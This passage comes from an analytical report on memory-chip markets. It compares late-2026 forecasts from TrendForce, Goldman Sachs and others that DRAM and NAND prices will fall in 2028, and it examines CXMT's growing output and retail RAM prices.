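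Two days later, TrendForce warned that overall DRAM buying had slowed slightly. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) gives TrendForce's reasons. Companies were reviewing their production plans for 2027 and 2028 because changes in US policy might delay data centres and international tensions were affecting where advanced chips could go and who could rent computing power. Nvidia might also change how it helps to finance neoclouds, whose large orders Kim had cited in July as evidence of demand. Such orders depend on borrowed money, so they could shrink quickly.

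On 25 August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would grow from 47% to 68%. For every $100 they spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48.

Cloud companies would therefore have to spend 9% less on processors, buildings and power while more than doubling their spending on memory. That's hard to believe, since memory is useless without processors. Deloitte had put memory's share of data-centre investment at only 36% in 2027, so Deloitte and TrendForce must define at least one of the two amounts differently. If TrendForce's estimate was even roughly right, prices could not keep rising quickly without cloud companies buying less. In November, TrendForce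 lowered its revenue forecasts for 2027, though it still expected DRAM revenue to grow by 69% to $1.15 trillion.

### Forecasts of falling prices in 2028

In its main scenario, TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to fall for the first time in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). If server purchases slowed more sharply and buyers used up their stocks, the first fall would come in the last quarter of 2027.

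Goldman Sachs lowered its price forecasts for 2028 as well. The table shows its old and new forecasts for the annual change in average price.

| | 2027, old | 2027, new | 2028, old | 2028, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | +32% | +32% | −5% | −19% |
| NAND | +30% | +20% | −14% | −21% |

*반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* (김, 2026) reports that Goldman thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM in 15 years, with supply 5.1% short of demand, but that the gap would narrow to 1.2% in 2028. This did not strictly contradict Samsung, because a 1.2% gap is still a shortage. Prices can fall during a shortage if the shortage eases, because buyers no longer have to outbid one another by as much.

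Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, contrasts TrendForce's forecast with the memory makers' statements. "Years earlier" is fair when the comparison is with SK hynix, which gave a date of 2030. But TrendForce and Samsung differ by a year at most, and TrendForce forecast when prices would fall, while Samsung forecast how long supply would stay scarce.

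Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, forecast the steepest fall. He thought DRAM would most likely drop from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*. In an extreme case, it could fall by 75%, to $4. His main forecast was close to Bernstein's from July, which works out to about $17.80 and $8.40 per gigabyte. Pu, TrendForce and Goldman now all expected prices to fall in 2028, whereas several of the summer's forecasters had expected them to stay high into that year or beyond.

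Investors had turned more pessimistic too. Samsung's shares closed at 177,500 won on 23 November, their lowest close since March and 14% below that of 30 July. Morgan Stanley had cut its target prices for Samsung and SK hynix two weeks earlier, because it expected new fabs to start up from late 2027 and reduce profits from 2028.

Goldman also estimated that if memory prices fell as much as in recent severe slumps, Samsung's operating profit in 2028 would be 54% below Goldman's main forecast, but still 35% of revenue. In 2023, the chip division lost money in every quarter. Samsung would do better in 2028 mainly because prices would start falling from a far higher level.

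Goldman also estimated that DRAM prices would have to fall 32–54% below its main forecast before customers had a clear financial reason to break their multi-year contracts. For 2028, that means prices 45–63% below the 2027 average. Pu's main forecast, that prices will halve from their peak, would bring them close to the point where some customers might gain by leaving. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, argued that customers would not break the contracts lightly, because their own managers had negotiated the terms and the contracts include strict payment obligations.

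### CXMT's contribution to supply in 2028

Goldman attributed the smaller DRAM gap in 2028 mainly to more Chinese supply and weaker demand from phones and PCs. It expected CXMT's bit output to grow by 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028, which would make CXMT's 2028 output about 80% higher than in 2026. TechRadar reports that other research firms similarly think CXMT could double its production by 2028.

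In the summer, Counterpoint had expected CXMT to make about 11% of the world's DRAM bits by 2028, up from about 9%. Goldman's growth rates lead to the same share if all other makers together grow by 20% a year:

| Units of DRAM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 9 | 16 |
| All other makers | 91 | 131 |
| World | 100 | 147 |
| CXMT's share | 9% | 11% |

If CXMT also grew by only 20% a year, it would make 13 units in 2028 instead of 16. Its faster growth adds about 3 units, or 2% of world supply, but roughly half of that gain comes in 2027. Goldman's predicted shortage shrinks by 3.9 percentage points between 2027 and 2028, and CXMT's faster growth could account for about one point, or a quarter, of that improvement. The rest would have to come from weaker demand or more supply from the other makers.

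Forecasters became gloomier about prices between July and November, when the main changes were in demand. Chinese cloud companies cut orders, phone and PC makers bought less, and doubts grew about how many data centres would open on time. The figures for CXMT hardly changed, so higher estimates of Chinese output don't explain the gloomier forecasts.

Goldman also expected CXMT to start supplying older types of HBM in 2027 and to have 6% of the HBM market in 2028. Making HBM would reduce the amount of ordinary DRAM CXMT supplies and might help Chinese AI companies more than phone and PC makers.

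### Shops and module makers

The easing had not reached American shops by the end of November. A 32 GB kit of DDR5 memory for a PC cost about $675 on average and was still getting more expensive, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). That is about $21 per gigabyte, compared with the average of roughly $15 that memory makers received in the third quarter. The difference has to cover the module maker, the distributor and the shop. It may also reflect how little memory independent module makers were getting.

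Memory supply seems to have got worse during the autumn. In September, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) linked the worsening imbalance between supply and demand to the multi-year contracts that memory makers kept signing. On 27 October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30–50% for the next two to three quarters.

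Samsung's DRAM shipments had just grown and it was trying to increase production further, so the sources can't have meant total output. They were probably describing what was left for smaller buyers after large customers had received their share. If so, their estimate is less severe than the 70% cut for 2027 that Apacer's chief executive had considered possible in July, though it covers a shorter period.

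Storage may get cheaper first, but shoppers could miss part of the benefit. TrendForce expected phone and PC makers to put less flash in each device to avoid raising prices. A laptop that costs the same but has a 512 GB drive instead of a 1 TB one is worse value, even if flash has become cheaper.
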